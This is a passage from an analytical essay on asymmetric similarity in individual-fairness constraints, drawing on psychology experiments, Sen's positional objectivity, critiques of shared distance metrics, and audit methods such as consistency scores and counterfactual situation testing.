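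The second experiment used 30 more varied pairs, such as zebra and skunk, and 261 students. Three measures of prominence together explained between 3% and 14% of the variation in asymmetry from pair to pair, which was not statistically significant. The students listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, as the focusing hypothesis predicts. This shows that they treated the comparisons as directional, but their greater attention to the subject did not appear in the ratings.

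An asymmetry appeared only in the third experiment, in which each person rated a pair in one direction and then immediately in the other. Similarity averaged 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject. The difference was in the predicted direction for 9 of 12 pairs, a proportion close to the 15 of 21 in Tversky's data. But asking both questions in a row signals that the order is supposed to matter, so some people may have looked for a reason to give different answers. Aguilar and Medin conclude that rating asymmetries are weak and appear only under narrow conditions.

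Their criticism applies to ratings, and the evidence that people prefer one direction of comparison is much stronger. But a bank can't use a preference for comparing Ana with Ben, rather than Ben with Ana, as the bound in a fairness constraint. The bound has to be a number, and the asymmetry is least reliable in numerical ratings.

### Judgments about oneself and others

For personal distances, the relevant comparisons are between oneself and other people. Holyoak and Gordon (1983), in *Social Reference Points*, asked 196 students to rate how similar they and a friend they knew very well were on ten dimensions, from shyness to height. Half answered questions such as "How similar is your friend to you in shyness?", which make the self the referent, and half answered the reverse. On a 9-point scale, similarity averaged 6.20 when the self was the referent and 5.78 when the friend was. The difference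 was statistically significant and about as large for physical dimensions as for personality. This suggests that the direction of the question affects the answer even for traits that can be measured objectively, such as height.

Their explanation is that people know more about themselves than about anyone else, so the self plays the role that China plays in the country pairs. In a second experiment, which supports this explanation, Holyoak and Gordon asked 128 students to compare themselves with nine campus stereotypes and then list each stereotype's attributes. The asymmetry was almost a full point for "co-op member", a stereotype the students could say little about. For "jock" and "preppie", which they could say a lot about, it was reversed, though not significantly. Across the nine stereotypes, the asymmetry tended to be smaller when students listed more attributes (r = −0.85). Srull and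 Gaelick published another study of the self as a habitual reference point in the same year.

The wording of these questions imposes a direction that people might not choose themselves. Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal (1996), in *Is the Self-Concept a Habitual Referent in Judgments of Similarity?*, compared such questions with a display that placed the self above or below the other person and left the direction open. The asymmetry appeared only with the directional questions. With the open display, ratings were about as high as when the question made the self the referent, which suggests that people compare others with themselves unless told otherwise. They found the same pattern for familiar and unfamiliar countries. When Aguilar and Medin repeated the country comparison with the same materials, the difference was less than a tenth of a point and not significant.

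Other researchers attribute the effect to motives. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2015), in *Similarity as threat*, found that people feel less unique when they think of themselves as similar to others than when they think of others as similar to them, and that the asymmetry is larger in people with a strong need to be unique. A follow-up, *Further Support for the Motivational Explanation of Self-Other Similarity Judgment Asymmetry*, found the asymmetry in these people only for attributes that are difficult to falsify. This is hard to reconcile with Holyoak and Gordon's result for height and weight. White (2008), in *Self–other similarity judgment asymmetries reverse …*, reports that the direction of the asymmetry depends on whom people compare themselves with. If these explanations are right, a personal distance partly measures how someone wants to see themselves, which has little to do with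 whether they should get a loan.

### Whether two people agree about each other

The self–other experiments do not show that personal distances are asymmetric, because they compare two answers from the same person, whereas d(Ana, Ben) and d(Ben, Ana) come from two people. Ana says how similar Ben is to her, and Ben says how similar Ana is to him, so both answers have the same form. If using oneself as the referent raises every similarity rating by the same amount, both distances fall by the same amount and a symmetric table stays symmetric.

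The wording of the question still affects how strict the constraint is. Holyoak and Gordon's gap of 0.42 is about 5% of a 9-point scale's range. On a scale from 0 to 1, asking "How similar is Ben to you?" instead of "How similar are you to Ben?" would reduce the average distance by about 0.05, which is as much as the entire distance Ana put between herself and Ben in the earlier table.

The table is asymmetric only if the two people disagree about how similar they are. Malloy tested whether people do in *Self-referenced interpersonal similarity phenomena*, using 450 pairs of people who knew each other well, 150 each from families, groups of friends and groups of co-workers. Participants rated how similar the others were to themselves and predicted how the others would rate them. They expected the others to reciprocate their ratings far more than the others did, and their predictions were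 inaccurate. Families were a partial exception. When one member saw another as similar beyond what their general tendencies as raters would explain, the other tended to agree.

This is the best evidence for asymmetric personal distances, and it doesn't depend on Tversky's theory or on the order of words in a question. But it concerns general similarity between acquaintances. Loan applicants are mostly strangers, and they would have to judge similarity in creditworthiness. They might disagree more than acquaintances do, because they know less about each other, or they might disagree less, because the question is narrower.

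### Power and social distance

Disagreement matters more for fairness if it follows a pattern, and differences in power might produce one. In *The social distance theory of power*, Magee and Smith (2013) start from the idea that when two people depend on each other unequally, the one who depends less has power over the other. They propose that this inequality makes the more powerful person feel more distant than the weaker one does. A manager, for example, would feel further from an assistant than the assistant feels from the manager.

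If similarity followed the same pattern, the one-sided constraint would favour the weaker party. The assistant's small distance would limit how far ahead the manager could be, while the manager's large distance would let the assistant be well ahead.

The evidence on whether power increases social distance is mixed. Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues (2012) concluded from five experiments that it does. Their paper, *Power Increases Social Distance*, noted that many researchers had assumed the effect but few had tested it directly. A conference study covered in Live Science's *Power Leads to Illusions of Closeness* found the opposite. People who felt powerful felt closer to others, and they were less afraid of being judged because they felt more similar to the person judging them. Lammers later co-wrote a paper, which the University of Cologne lists for 2024, concluding that power increases the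 desire for social distance but reduces the sense of it.

The 2024 distinction may reconcile the findings, since a powerful person can want to keep others at a distance and still assume that those people are similar to them. A fairness definition uses perceived similarity, so the conference study is more relevant than a measure of how much company somebody wants. On that evidence, the manager's distance could be the smaller one, and the constraint would then limit the assistant's lead more strictly than the theory suggests. The weaker party's answers raise a separate problem, because people who expect little may not see themselves as similar to those who have more.

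### A symmetric distance with a bias for each item

Some psychologists accept that ratings are asymmetric and still keep a symmetric distance. Aguilar and Medin cite a defence of geometric models by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky (1991), *Stimulus bias, asymmetric similarity and classification*. The idea is that a response reflects both the similarity of the two items and a bias attached to each item separately. In its simplest form,

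rating(a, b) = m(a, b) + u(a) + v(b),

where m is symmetric, u(a) is the effect of having a as the subject, and v(b) is the effect of having b as the referent. When a and b change places, m stays the same and only the biases change. A prominent country might raise ratings whenever it is the referent, whatever the other country is.

The contrast model has the same form if salience adds up across features, because its asymmetry, (α − β)[f(B) − f(A)], is then a difference between one number for b and one number for a. In the example of the two files, the symmetric part is 2.2 and the bias adds or subtracts 0.8, which gives 3.0 and 1.4. The country ratings can't distinguish Tversky's account from the bias account, since both predict that less prominent countries will look more similar to prominent ones than the reverse.

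Some answers would count against both. An example is the earlier expert who found Ana more like Ben than like Chloe, Ben more like Chloe than like Ana, and Chloe more like Ana than like Ben. If we write the three judgments as inequalities between ratings and add them, every m and every v appears once on each side, so a number would have to be greater than itself. Giving each person a bias therefore cannot explain such a cycle. The questions that Olson and colleagues put to their simulated experts would be a good way to look for real cycles.

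For fairness, the important question is what the bias represents. Suppose a regulator publishes d(x, y) = m(x, y) + b(y) − b(x), with m symmetric and no distance negative. The one-sided constraint is then equivalent to

|[M(y) − b(y)] − [M(x) − b(x)]| ≤ m(x, y).

This is ordinary symmetric individual fairness, applied after subtracting a personal head start b from each person's chance. The merit distance is one example, where m is half the absolute difference in qualification and b is half of each person's qualification. With Ana's qualification at 0.8 and Ben's at 0.6, as before, m is 0.1 and the head starts are 0.4 and 0.3, which gives the same limits as earlier. Removing the bias b to get a "pure" distance would remove the rule's protection for the better-qualified applicant.

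In the contrast model, the direction of an asymmetry depends on salience rather than qualification. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002) reports that showing people one simple stimulus more often than another was enough to make their similarity ratings of the two asymmetric. If the same holds for people, a loan officer who has seen hundreds of applicants like Ben and few like Ana would see Ana as closer to Ben than Ben is to Ana. A bank that used the officer's ratings as its distance would then allow Ben a larger advantage over Ana than it would allow her over him, because he is a familiar type. I can't think of a good reason for a fairness standard to do that.

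Even a large and reliable asymmetry in people's judgments would not by itself justify an asymmetric standard. Tversky presents the axioms behind the contrast model as descriptive rather than prescriptive, unlike those of utility theory, which economists propose as principles of rational choice. He also accepts that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. These experiments don't address the moral question of whether a person's perception of unfairness gives them a justified complaint.

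### Learning an asymmetric similarity from data

A regulator who wanted an asymmetric distance could estimate α and β from examples instead of choosing them by hand, as Rahnama and Hüllermeier (2020) do in *Learning Tversky Similarity*. They describe each object by features that are either present or absent, give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and put the weighted features into the ratio model. The training data are pairs of objects labeled "similar" or "dissimilar". The error for a similar pair grows as its predicted similarity falls below 1, while a dissimilar pair adds error only if its predicted similarity exceeds a threshold. The algorithm adjusts α, β and the feature weights step by step to reduce the total error.

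In tests on two collections of labelled images, the method did better than learned versions of the standard Euclidean and cosine distances. The tests did not involve asymmetry, because Rahnama and Hüllermeier counted two images as similar if they belonged to the same class, such as "horse", and that relation is the same in both directions. They therefore fixed α = β. *Tversky Neural Networks*, a 2025 design, puts a differentiable form of Tversky's similarity inside a neural network, so that training can adjust the features as well as the weights.

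The same difficulty would arise with people if a bank's experts only marked pairs of applicants as similar or not. Their answers would contain no information about direction, so a learning algorithm could not use them to estimate a difference between α and β. The experts would have to say which applicant they were comparing with which, and enough of them would have to judge each pair in both directions to separate a real asymmetry from ordinary inconsistency.

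## The case for one shared distance and the case against it

A regulator could accept that people judge similarity asymmetrically and still impose one symmetric distance, since a fairness standard need not copy human judgment. There are good arguments for a single official distance, but most of them would also support a shared distance that differs by direction.

### Why everybody should share a distance

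A published distance gives people something definite to dispute. Dwork and colleagues point out that universities, lenders and advertisers already use distances, often without stating them, and argue that these should be public. An applicant who thinks a lender puts too much weight on postcodes could then object to that weight. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, adds that disagreements about a distance concern specific pairs of people, and hopes that these will be easier to settle than disagreements about hypothetical cases or group statistics.

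An official distance also restricts the decision-maker. A bank that set its own distance could place the people it wanted to exclude far from everybody else, and the constraint would then permit almost any treatment of them. Dwork and colleagues think an official distance helps the bank too, because the bank can pursue its own aims without worrying about the regulator. Personal distances would give power to the applicants, who might misreport their distances.

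The economist Amartya Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, contrasts two models of impartiality. Adam Smith imagined an outside spectator who considers everybody's point of view and then judges. Contract theorists such as John Rawls look for terms that the people affected could all accept. Sen notes that a settlement among a fixed group breaks down if the population can change, whereas a spectator can still judge. A bank's applicants change every day, which favours the spectator, but the spectator's verdict lacks the moral force of an agreement. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, suggests that people who all agreed on a metric in advance would have at least a provisional reason to accept the results, but loan applicants have rarely made such an agreement.

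A shared distance also separates disappointment from discrimination. Ben may be disappointed that Ana has a better chance of getting a loan, but he has a complaint under the rule only if the difference between their chances exceeds the official distance between them. If it does, he has a complaint even if he never noticed the difference.

None of these reasons depends on symmetry. A regulator could publish the merit distance, in which the distance from x to y measures how much better qualified y is than x, and forbid banks to alter it. It would be just as public and impartial as a symmetric distance, and just as useful for checking complaints.

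### Ilvento's arbiter

Ilvento proposes getting the official distance from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who is free of explicit bias, answers honestly and knows enough about the task to say who resembles whom. The main results assume either a single arbiter or several who agree on everything, with opinions that don't change during the questioning and answers that are consistent with one another. The arbiter doesn't have to explain the judgments or know a formula for them.

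The arbiter can say whether a is closer to b or to c, and exactly how far apart two people are. Exact distances are hard to give, so Ilvento's method uses few of them. It picks a representative person r, uses the easy comparisons to sort everybody by distance from r, and then gets exact distances from the arbiter at selected points in the sorted list. It estimates the distance between x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|. If d is a metric, this estimate never exceeds the true distance, by the triangle inequality. A procedure that satisfies the estimated limits therefore also satisfies the true ones, apart from a small rounding error.

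The absolute value makes the estimate symmetric, but a one-sided version works just as well. If the arbiter's distance is a quasi-metric, then d(r, y) ≤ d(r, x) + d(x, y), so

max(0, d(r, y) − d(r, x)) ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose the arbiter has the merit distance in mind. Ana's qualification is 0.8, Ben's is 0.6, and that of r, a poorly qualified applicant, is 0.2. Then d(r, Ana) = 0.6 and d(r, Ben) = 0.4. The one-sided estimate is 0.2 from Ben to Ana and 0 from Ana to Ben, which matches the merit distance exactly. The original estimate is 0.2 in both directions, so it would allow Ben to be ahead of Ana. An outside judge can therefore supply an asymmetric distance by answering no more questions than a symmetric one requires.

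The assumptions about the arbiter are harder to meet. Ilvento leaves open who should choose the arbiters, whether historically disadvantaged groups should appoint some of them, and whether candidates should have to pass a bias test. Ilvento suggests using the smallest of the arbiters' distances when they disagree slightly, and having them discuss the case when they disagree strongly. Where society has no settled view of who is similar, Ilvento thinks a fair procedure may be better than a rule about outcomes.

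### The argument against symmetry

Dwork and colleagues raised the possibility of more than one distance themselves. They imagine letting people choose from a menu of metrics, each protecting certain attributes, and ask whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different users. They leave the question open. A critic of symmetry could answer it with an argument from the nature of complaints:

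1. A complaint of unfairness is one person's complaint about their own treatment compared with somebody else's.
2. Whether the complaint is justified can depend on the position of the person who makes it.
3. Position need not have the same effect when the two people change places.

If all three premises are true, a symmetric distance cannot express every justified complaint, because it sets the same limit on Ana's lead over Ben as on Ben's lead over Ana.

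Some complaints of unfairness are not comparative, however. Will Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) describes a college admissions system that rejects everybody. Capable applicants can rightly call this unfair, although the system treats everybody the same. In another case, the makers of a system that predicts reoffending raise everybody's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Rejecting everybody satisfies individual fairness under any distance. Raising every score equally leaves the gaps between people unchanged, so a system that satisfied individual fairness beforehand still does. These cases narrow the first premise to comparative complaints, but this does not damage the argument, because individual fairness addresses only those complaints.

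Some comparative complaints also can't be expressed by any distance, symmetric or not. Ilvento gives the example of a tax system that treats the richest and the poorest alike but the middle class differently. A poor taxpayer could reasonably object to paying the same rate as a millionaire, but distances are never negative, so equal treatment always satisfies the constraint. Adding a rule that different people must receive different treatment isn't simple either. Ilvento points out that if three people are all the same nonzero distance from one another, no yes-or-no decision can preserve those distances, because three probabilities of a yes can't all differ by the same amount unless they are equal.

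### Feeling wronged and being wronged

One objection to the second premise is that a person can feel wronged without being wronged. Ana may resent Ben's loan simply because she dislikes him. If her position were only a matter of how she feels, a regulator would be right to ignore it.

Sen offers a middle view, which he also set out in a 1993 article, *Positional Objectivity*. The moon looks small from the earth. This depends on where the observer is, but anyone else standing there can confirm it, and it doesn't conflict with the moon having looked big to Neil Armstrong. Sen calls such a judgment positionally objective. A judgment is subjective if the person made it up without looking, or if others in the same position can't reproduce it. Sen uses "trans-positional" for a judgment that combines what people see from several positions. In their reading of Sen, Baujard and Gilardone (2016) stress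 that positional views are not mere preferences, and that a person's view can become more trans-positional while remaining their own.

The idea is only useful if there is a limit on what counts as part of a position. In one of Sen's examples, a terrified person mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun. If the position includes the terror, the mistake is positionally objective, since anybody that frightened might make it. If the position includes only seeing an umbrella in good light, the mistake isn't positionally objective. Sen makes the same point about societies that reserve certain jobs for men, where many people believe that women lack the skills for them. Living in such a society doesn't force anybody to believe this, so the belief isn't positionally objective either. A fairness rule would have to leave fear, envy and prejudice out of the description of an applicant's position, or every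 complaint would be justified.

The remaining differences are mostly in information and role. Differences in information give little support to asymmetry, because they disappear once the information is shared. If someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it and covers it, everyone else should still bet as if the chance of heads were 50% until the coin is uncovered. Similarly, an applicant may know that she took a year away from school because of illness, while an arbiter sees only the gap. Ilvento would let the arbiter ask about the gap, because a year of illness and a year's suspension call for different comparisons. Once the reason is in the file, the arbiter can use a symmetric distance.

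Differences in role remain even when everybody knows the facts. Sen argues that a murderer has reason to view the death differently from someone who failed to prevent it, even if they share the same values. He gives the examples of Macbeth and Othello, who cannot see what they have done as a bystander could. By the same reasoning, a person who has wronged somebody may have a weaker complaint about falling behind the person they wronged than a stranger would.

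If a complaint is positionally objective, other people can work out what it would be from that position. A regulator could therefore write the result into an official distance without asking each applicant. So Sen's view supports an asymmetric shared distance better than it supports letting people set their own distances.

### Correcting the inputs

A defender of symmetry can accept that position matters and still reject the third premise. They can argue that an apparent asymmetry shows that the information about one person is misleading and should be corrected. Dwork and colleagues mention that some admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. They also suggest adjusting the metric itself, so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. The adjusted metric remains symmetric, and it should stay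 as close as possible to the old one while making the two groups similar on average.

In Fleisher's admissions case, a white applicant has an SAT score of 1400 and a black applicant has 1250. The college adds points to black applicants' scores because the test may be biased and these students typically have less access to preparation. Fleisher says an appropriate distance would count the two applicants as similar.

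Call them Erik and Maya, and suppose that 100 SAT points correspond to a distance of 0.10. If Erik's chance of admission is 0.60, the range of chances that the college may give Maya depends on how many points it adds to her score and on which distance it uses:

| Points added to Maya's score | Absolute difference (symmetric) | Merit distance (asymmetric) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
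| 100 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| 150 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.65 |

The symmetric version can express the judgment that Erik and Maya are equals, but not that one of them is stronger. If we add 150 points to Maya's score, the two must have the same chance, and an asymmetric distance could do no better. Adding 100 points leaves her slightly behind Erik and adding 200 puts her slightly ahead, yet the permitted range for her chance is the same in both cases. Correcting the scores changes the width of that range but always leaves Erik's chance in the middle.

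The asymmetric version can express who is stronger, but it depends more heavily on the correction. With no points added, it never allows Maya to be ahead of Erik, whereas the symmetric version would allow her a lead of 0.15. Fleisher criticizes merit-based definitions of fairness for this reason, arguing that oppression affects who acquires merit, so a rule based on merit is likely to reproduce the effects of oppression.

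The defender can also reply that a college that wants to admit Maya can place her at the top of the symmetric range. This is true, but it relies on the goodwill of the decision-maker, whom the framework was designed not to trust. Another reply is to adjust the outcomes instead of the scores, by giving Maya a head start before comparing the two chances. With a head start of 0.025 and a symmetric distance of 0.025, she can be ahead by anything from 0 to 0.05. This is exactly the asymmetric rule in the last row, so the two sides then disagree only about how to write the rule down.

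### Complaints about one particular person

Corrections of this kind work when the relevant fact concerns one person, such as poor access to test preparation, but fail when it concerns a pair. Suppose Tom once took credit for Priya's work, and both are now candidates for promotion, along with Lena, who is equally good and had nothing to do with it. Their employer decides that Priya may be ahead of Tom by up to 0.10, but Tom may never be ahead of Priya. Lena may be ahead of or behind either of them by up to 0.05.

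Adding head starts to a symmetric distance cannot produce this rule. The limits between Lena and Priya are the same in both directions, so they need equal head starts, and the same is true of Lena and Tom. Priya and Tom would then have equal head starts too. That would make the limits between them the same in both directions, but under this rule they differ. An asymmetric distance expresses the rule directly and still satisfies the triangle inequality.

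This is the best case for the third premise, but it depends on whether an old wrong should affect a promotion. A defender of symmetry would say that the employer should discipline Tom, compensate Priya and then judge all three on their work. That is often the better policy, since a promotion rule that tracked every grievance in an office would be unworkable. The defender's reply is less convincing when no other remedy is available, or when the wrong damaged the record the employer is relying on and nobody can say by how much.

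### Fleisher's objections to a single distance

Most published criticism of the official distance has little to do with symmetry. Fleisher raises four problems: similar treatment isn't enough for fairness, human arbiters are biased, choosing a distance requires prior moral judgments, and some values can't be measured on a common scale. In a footnote, Fleisher extends all four to numerical distances that are not metrics. An asymmetric distance would not solve the first problem, because rejecting everybody would still satisfy the requirement to treat similar people similarly.

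Researchers who use arbiters often hope that errors will cancel out if they combine enough judgments. Fleisher replies that this works only for random errors. If most arbiters share an implicit bias, it will remain in the combined distance, and Ilvento's arbiter is free only of explicit bias. Ilvento acknowledges the danger and suggests checking some answers by showing other arbiters the same case with race or gender removed or changed. Fleisher recommends also using group statistics, which can reveal bias that is invisible in any single pair. An asymmetric distance might make the problem slightly worse, because people's judgments of similarity can depend on which person is more familiar, and the distance could carry that effect into the constraint.

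A more fundamental problem is that individual fairness depends on prior moral judgments. Fleisher compares the college that adds points to black applicants' scores with one whose system has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. The second system predicts success accurately because racism at the college and in the job market holds black students back. Each system can satisfy individual fairness under a suitable distance, so the principle of treating similar people similarly cannot determine which use of race is fair. Someone has to decide that before choosing a distance. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness helps people apply moral judgments consistently but cannot define fairness.

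An asymmetric distance requires one more moral judgment, about who may be further ahead. A symmetric distance offers some protection against a racist regulator, who could allow white applicants a large lead only by allowing black applicants the same lead. The protection is weak, though, because a college that prefers white applicants could give them the lead and never give it to black applicants.

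Fleisher's argument about incommensurable values compares two applicants, Bridget and Claire, with an ideal applicant, Alice. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. It still can't decide after Claire retakes the test and scores 1320. Fleisher reasons that Bridget must be as far from Alice as Claire was before the retest, and also as far as Claire is after it. Claire's distance from Alice must then be the same before and after, but her higher score brings her closer. All three distances are measured from Alice, so dropping symmetry does not remove the contradiction.

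The weak step is inferring equal distance from indecision. A fairness constraint needs limits on how far one person may be ahead of another, and a committee can set those limits without ranking everybody by closeness to an ideal. It could decide that neither Bridget nor Claire may be more than 0.10 ahead of the other, before or after the retest. It could also decide that an applicant with Claire's new file may be up to 0.02 ahead of one with her old file, and never behind. These limits are consistent, and they let the committee stay undecided about Bridget while recognizing that Claire has improved.

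Guaranteeing that the better file is "never behind" requires an asymmetric distance. A symmetric one would either require the same chance for both of Claire's files or allow the better file to do worse. Fleisher considers using a partial ranking instead of a distance, but worries that it wouldn't show how large the differences are. An asymmetric distance can give both the order and the sizes, since a zero in one direction sets the order and the other numbers set the sizes. The committee would still have to justify the 0.10, and Fleisher is right that incommensurable values make this difficult.

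### Distances that rule out almost nothing

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) shows that a bad choice of distance and features can make the requirement rule out almost nothing. Suppose the data about each person include something unique, such as a fingerprint, and the distance is 1 between any two people who differ in any way. No two people then count as similar. Since chances can't differ by more than 1, every possible procedure satisfies the requirement. Räz argues that less extreme distances have the same problem if they give a lot of weight to features that distinguish individuals.

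Making the distance asymmetric does not by itself protect people. A distance of 1 from Ana to Ben and 0.9 from Ben to Ana is asymmetric, yet it permits almost any difference in how they are treated. The merit distance gives more protection because it never allows a less qualified person to be ahead of a more qualified one, however detailed the data are.

Räz also shows how to manipulate a fair set of scores without changing the distance. One method is to reverse the whole order, which leaves every gap the same size. A subtler method, the "folding attack", reverses the order within a chosen interval and moves everybody above it down. If four candidates have scores of 40, 55, 65 and 80, folding the interval from 50 to 70 changes their scores to 40, 45, 35 and 40. No gap has grown, so the new scores satisfy any symmetric distance that the old ones did. Yet the candidate who had 65 is now last,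 and the one who had 80 is tied with the one who had 40. Someone wanting to harm a group concentrated in that interval could use this attack to put its weaker members ahead of its stronger ones.

Räz concludes that limits on gaps are too weak when the order of the scores matters, and suggests also requiring decisions to preserve that order. The merit distance comes close to requiring this. If the original scores measure qualification correctly, it rules out both the reversal and the fold, because each puts a less qualified person ahead of a more qualified one. It still allows a manipulator to lower everybody's score by the same amount, which could move a group from just above a pass mark to below it, or to give everybody in an interval the same score.

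A bank could still manipulate the merit distance if it could choose how to measure qualification. It could set each person's qualification equal to the chance it already wanted to give them, and its decisions would then always satisfy the constraint. The reason for not letting the bank choose a symmetric distance therefore applies equally to an asymmetric one.

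## Audits in which the comparison runs one way

An audit can compare people in one direction only, even if the distance is symmetric and no one's judgment is involved. If three applicants are placed on a line, with Ana at 0, Ben at 1 and Chloe at 1.5, Ana's nearest neighbour is Ben, but Ben's is Chloe. An auditor who checks each person against their nearest neighbour therefore checks Ana against Ben, but never Ben against Ana.

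This happens because the number of neighbours is fixed. If the auditor compared everyone with all the people within a certain radius, the comparisons would be mutual, since Ana is exactly as far from Ben as he is from her. But a radius of 0.7 would give Ana no comparison at all, and in a crowded part of the line it might take in thousands of people. Fixing the number of neighbours, k, gives every case the same amount of evidence, at the price of lists that need not be mutual. (These lists come from the data, unlike similarity sets that people name themselves.)

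### The consistency score

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, use such lists to measure whether a model treats similar people alike. They take the gap between each person's prediction and the predictions for that person's k nearest neighbours, average the gaps over all N people, and subtract the result from 1:

consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |ŷₙ − (1/k) Σ ŷⱼ|,

where ŷₙ is the prediction for person n and the inner sum runs over n's neighbours j. The published formula omits the 1/k in front of the inner sum, which must be a slip. With k = 5, a bank that accepted everybody would score 0.2 instead of 1.

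Suppose k = 1 and the bank refuses one of the three applicants on the line. If it refuses Ana, only her own comparison shows a gap, and the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If it refuses Chloe, her comparison with Ben and his with her both show a gap, so the score is 0.33. If it refuses Ben, all three comparisons show a gap and the score is 0. A single refusal lowers the score least when the bank refuses Ana, because she is nobody's nearest neighbor. An applicant with an unusual file is likely to be in her position, so a high consistency score gives the least information about the people for whom a model's predictions may be worst.

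The lists determine who is compared with whom, but the score doesn't show who was treated worse. Because it uses an absolute value, accepting Ana and refusing the other two also gives 0.67.

The model that Zemel and colleagues were testing comes close to a different kind of asymmetric distance. It replaces each person's file with probabilities of matching various typical profiles. When it measures the distance from a person to a profile, it weights each feature differently for the protected group than for everybody else. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one where good grades in economics predict success at university and one where excellence in sport does. Suppose the weights for Ana's group count only economics, the weights for Ben's count only sport, and Ana and Ben differ by 0.1 in economics and 0.5 in sport. The formula squares the differences, so they would be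 0.01 apart with Ana's weights and 0.25 apart with Ben's. Zemel and colleagues measure distances only between people and profiles, so they never have to choose between these two numbers.

### Situation testing

Situation testing began as a legal method in which investigators compare the treatment of two people who are alike except for a protected trait such as gender. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted it to records of past decisions, where nobody can send in matched applicants. They look for a significant difference in treatment between a person's neighbours inside the protected group and those outside it. Before training a new model, they change the decisions in the cases where they find discrimination, so that the model doesn't learn it.

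Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, set out a version of the test with these steps:

1. Choose a complainant, for example a woman who applied for a loan.
2. Find the k women most similar to her (the control group) and the k men most similar to her (the test group). The distance averages the differences on each feature and ignores gender. A numerical difference counts as a fraction of that feature's range, and a categorical one as 0 or 1.
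3. Subtract the share of the men whom the bank refused from the share of the women whom it refused.
4. Report possible discrimination if the result, Δp, exceeds a tolerance, usually zero, and check whether it is statistically significant.

Suppose k = 30 and the bank refused 18 of the 30 women and 9 of the 30 men. Then Δp = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Its standard error is √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)/30], or about 0.12, so the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 0.10. Because this is above zero, the case counts as significant.

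The test has a direction both in how it chooses comparisons and in which gaps it counts. On the line, the man nearest to Ana is Ben, but the woman nearest to Ben is Chloe. If the bank refused Ana and accepted the other two, an auditor who started with Ana and looked for the nearest man would see a difference, while one who started with Ben and looked for the nearest woman would not. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes the same restriction in existing individual criteria, which compare a disadvantaged person only with the k nearest favoured ones. The test also counts a gap only when the refusal rate is higher among the women. Alvarez and Ruggieri can reverse the inequality to look for favourable treatment, but they do so mainly for illustration because they find no clear legal account of what such a result would mean.

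### Starting from the complainant's counterfactual

A woman may earn less than she would if she were a man. Comparing her with men on the same salary then treats them as equals, even though they had to overcome different obstacles. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has criticized tests of discrimination on this ground, and Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) developed a method from that criticism in the first version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing*.

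They keep the control group, the k women nearest to the complainant, but build the test group from the k men nearest to her counterfactual, an estimate of what her file would contain if she were a man. The estimate requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how gender affects salary and how both affect savings. The auditor works out which part of her file the equations leave unexplained, holds that part fixed, changes her gender in the model, and recalculates her salary and savings. In their example, the counterfactual for a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a bank balance under $8,000 is a man with a salary of about $50,800 and a balance of about $13,900.

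The causal model need not make the distance asymmetric. Suppose it implies that being a woman lowers everybody's salary by the same amount, s. The distance from a woman earning x to a man earning y is then |x + s − y|, and the distance from him to her is |y − s − x|, which is the same number. In this case, the one-way comparison comes entirely from the neighbour lists and from testing only women's complaints. If women instead earn 80% of what they would earn as men, the distance from her to him is |x/0.8 − y| and the distance from him to her is |0.8y − x|, which is always 0.8 times as large.

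Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both tests on two datasets. The first contains 5,000 synthetic loan applicants, whose finances they generated from a known causal model that lowers women's salaries and balances. The second contains real grades and test scores for 21,790 applicants to American law schools, although the admission rule is their own invention, modelled on the entry requirements of Yale. With k = 15, they found the following numbers of cases, with the statistically significant ones in brackets:

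| Data and protected trait | Standard test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, gender | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Law school, race | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school, gender | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |
| Law school, race and gender combined | 14 (14) | 130 (130) |

The counterfactual test found five times as many cases in the loan data. In the law school data, it found almost eight times as many for race but only one more for gender, and fewer of its gender cases were significant. Its relative advantage shrinks as the groups grow. With k = 250, it found 534 cases in the loan data, compared with 204.

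The last row treats non-white women as a single category. Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested them separately by race and by gender, and counted a case only if both tests found discrimination. This reduced the 130 cases to 8, because for most of these women the test by gender alone showed almost no difference. They note that EU law recognizes only claims that treat race and gender separately, so whether a complainant has a case can depend on which counterfactual she starts from.

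A test that finds more cases isn't necessarily better. The bank's rule in the loan data never uses gender, so a man and a woman with the same finances always get the same answer. Among the cases that only the counterfactual test found, the bank had refused 92% of the women in the control groups and 99% of the men with similar finances. It had refused only 5% of the men in the counterfactual test groups. These women are victims of discrimination only if the bank should make up for the lower pay that the causal model attributes to gender. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard such cases as preliminary evidence of indirect discrimination, which a bank could still rebut by showing that it needs to know an applicant's salary.

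The 55 cases from the standard test are odd for the opposite reason. Since the rule ignores gender, the two groups can differ only if the nearest men and the nearest women have different finances. The bank accepts anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The averages that Alvarez and Ruggieri report for these cases give totals of about $224,800 for the women and $227,900 for the men, just below and just above the cut-off. This is probably because high earners are more common among the men, so a search around a woman near the cut-off finds men who are slightly richer than she is and women who are slightly poorer. The neighbour lists can therefore produce a gap between the groups even when the bank treats people with the same finances identically.

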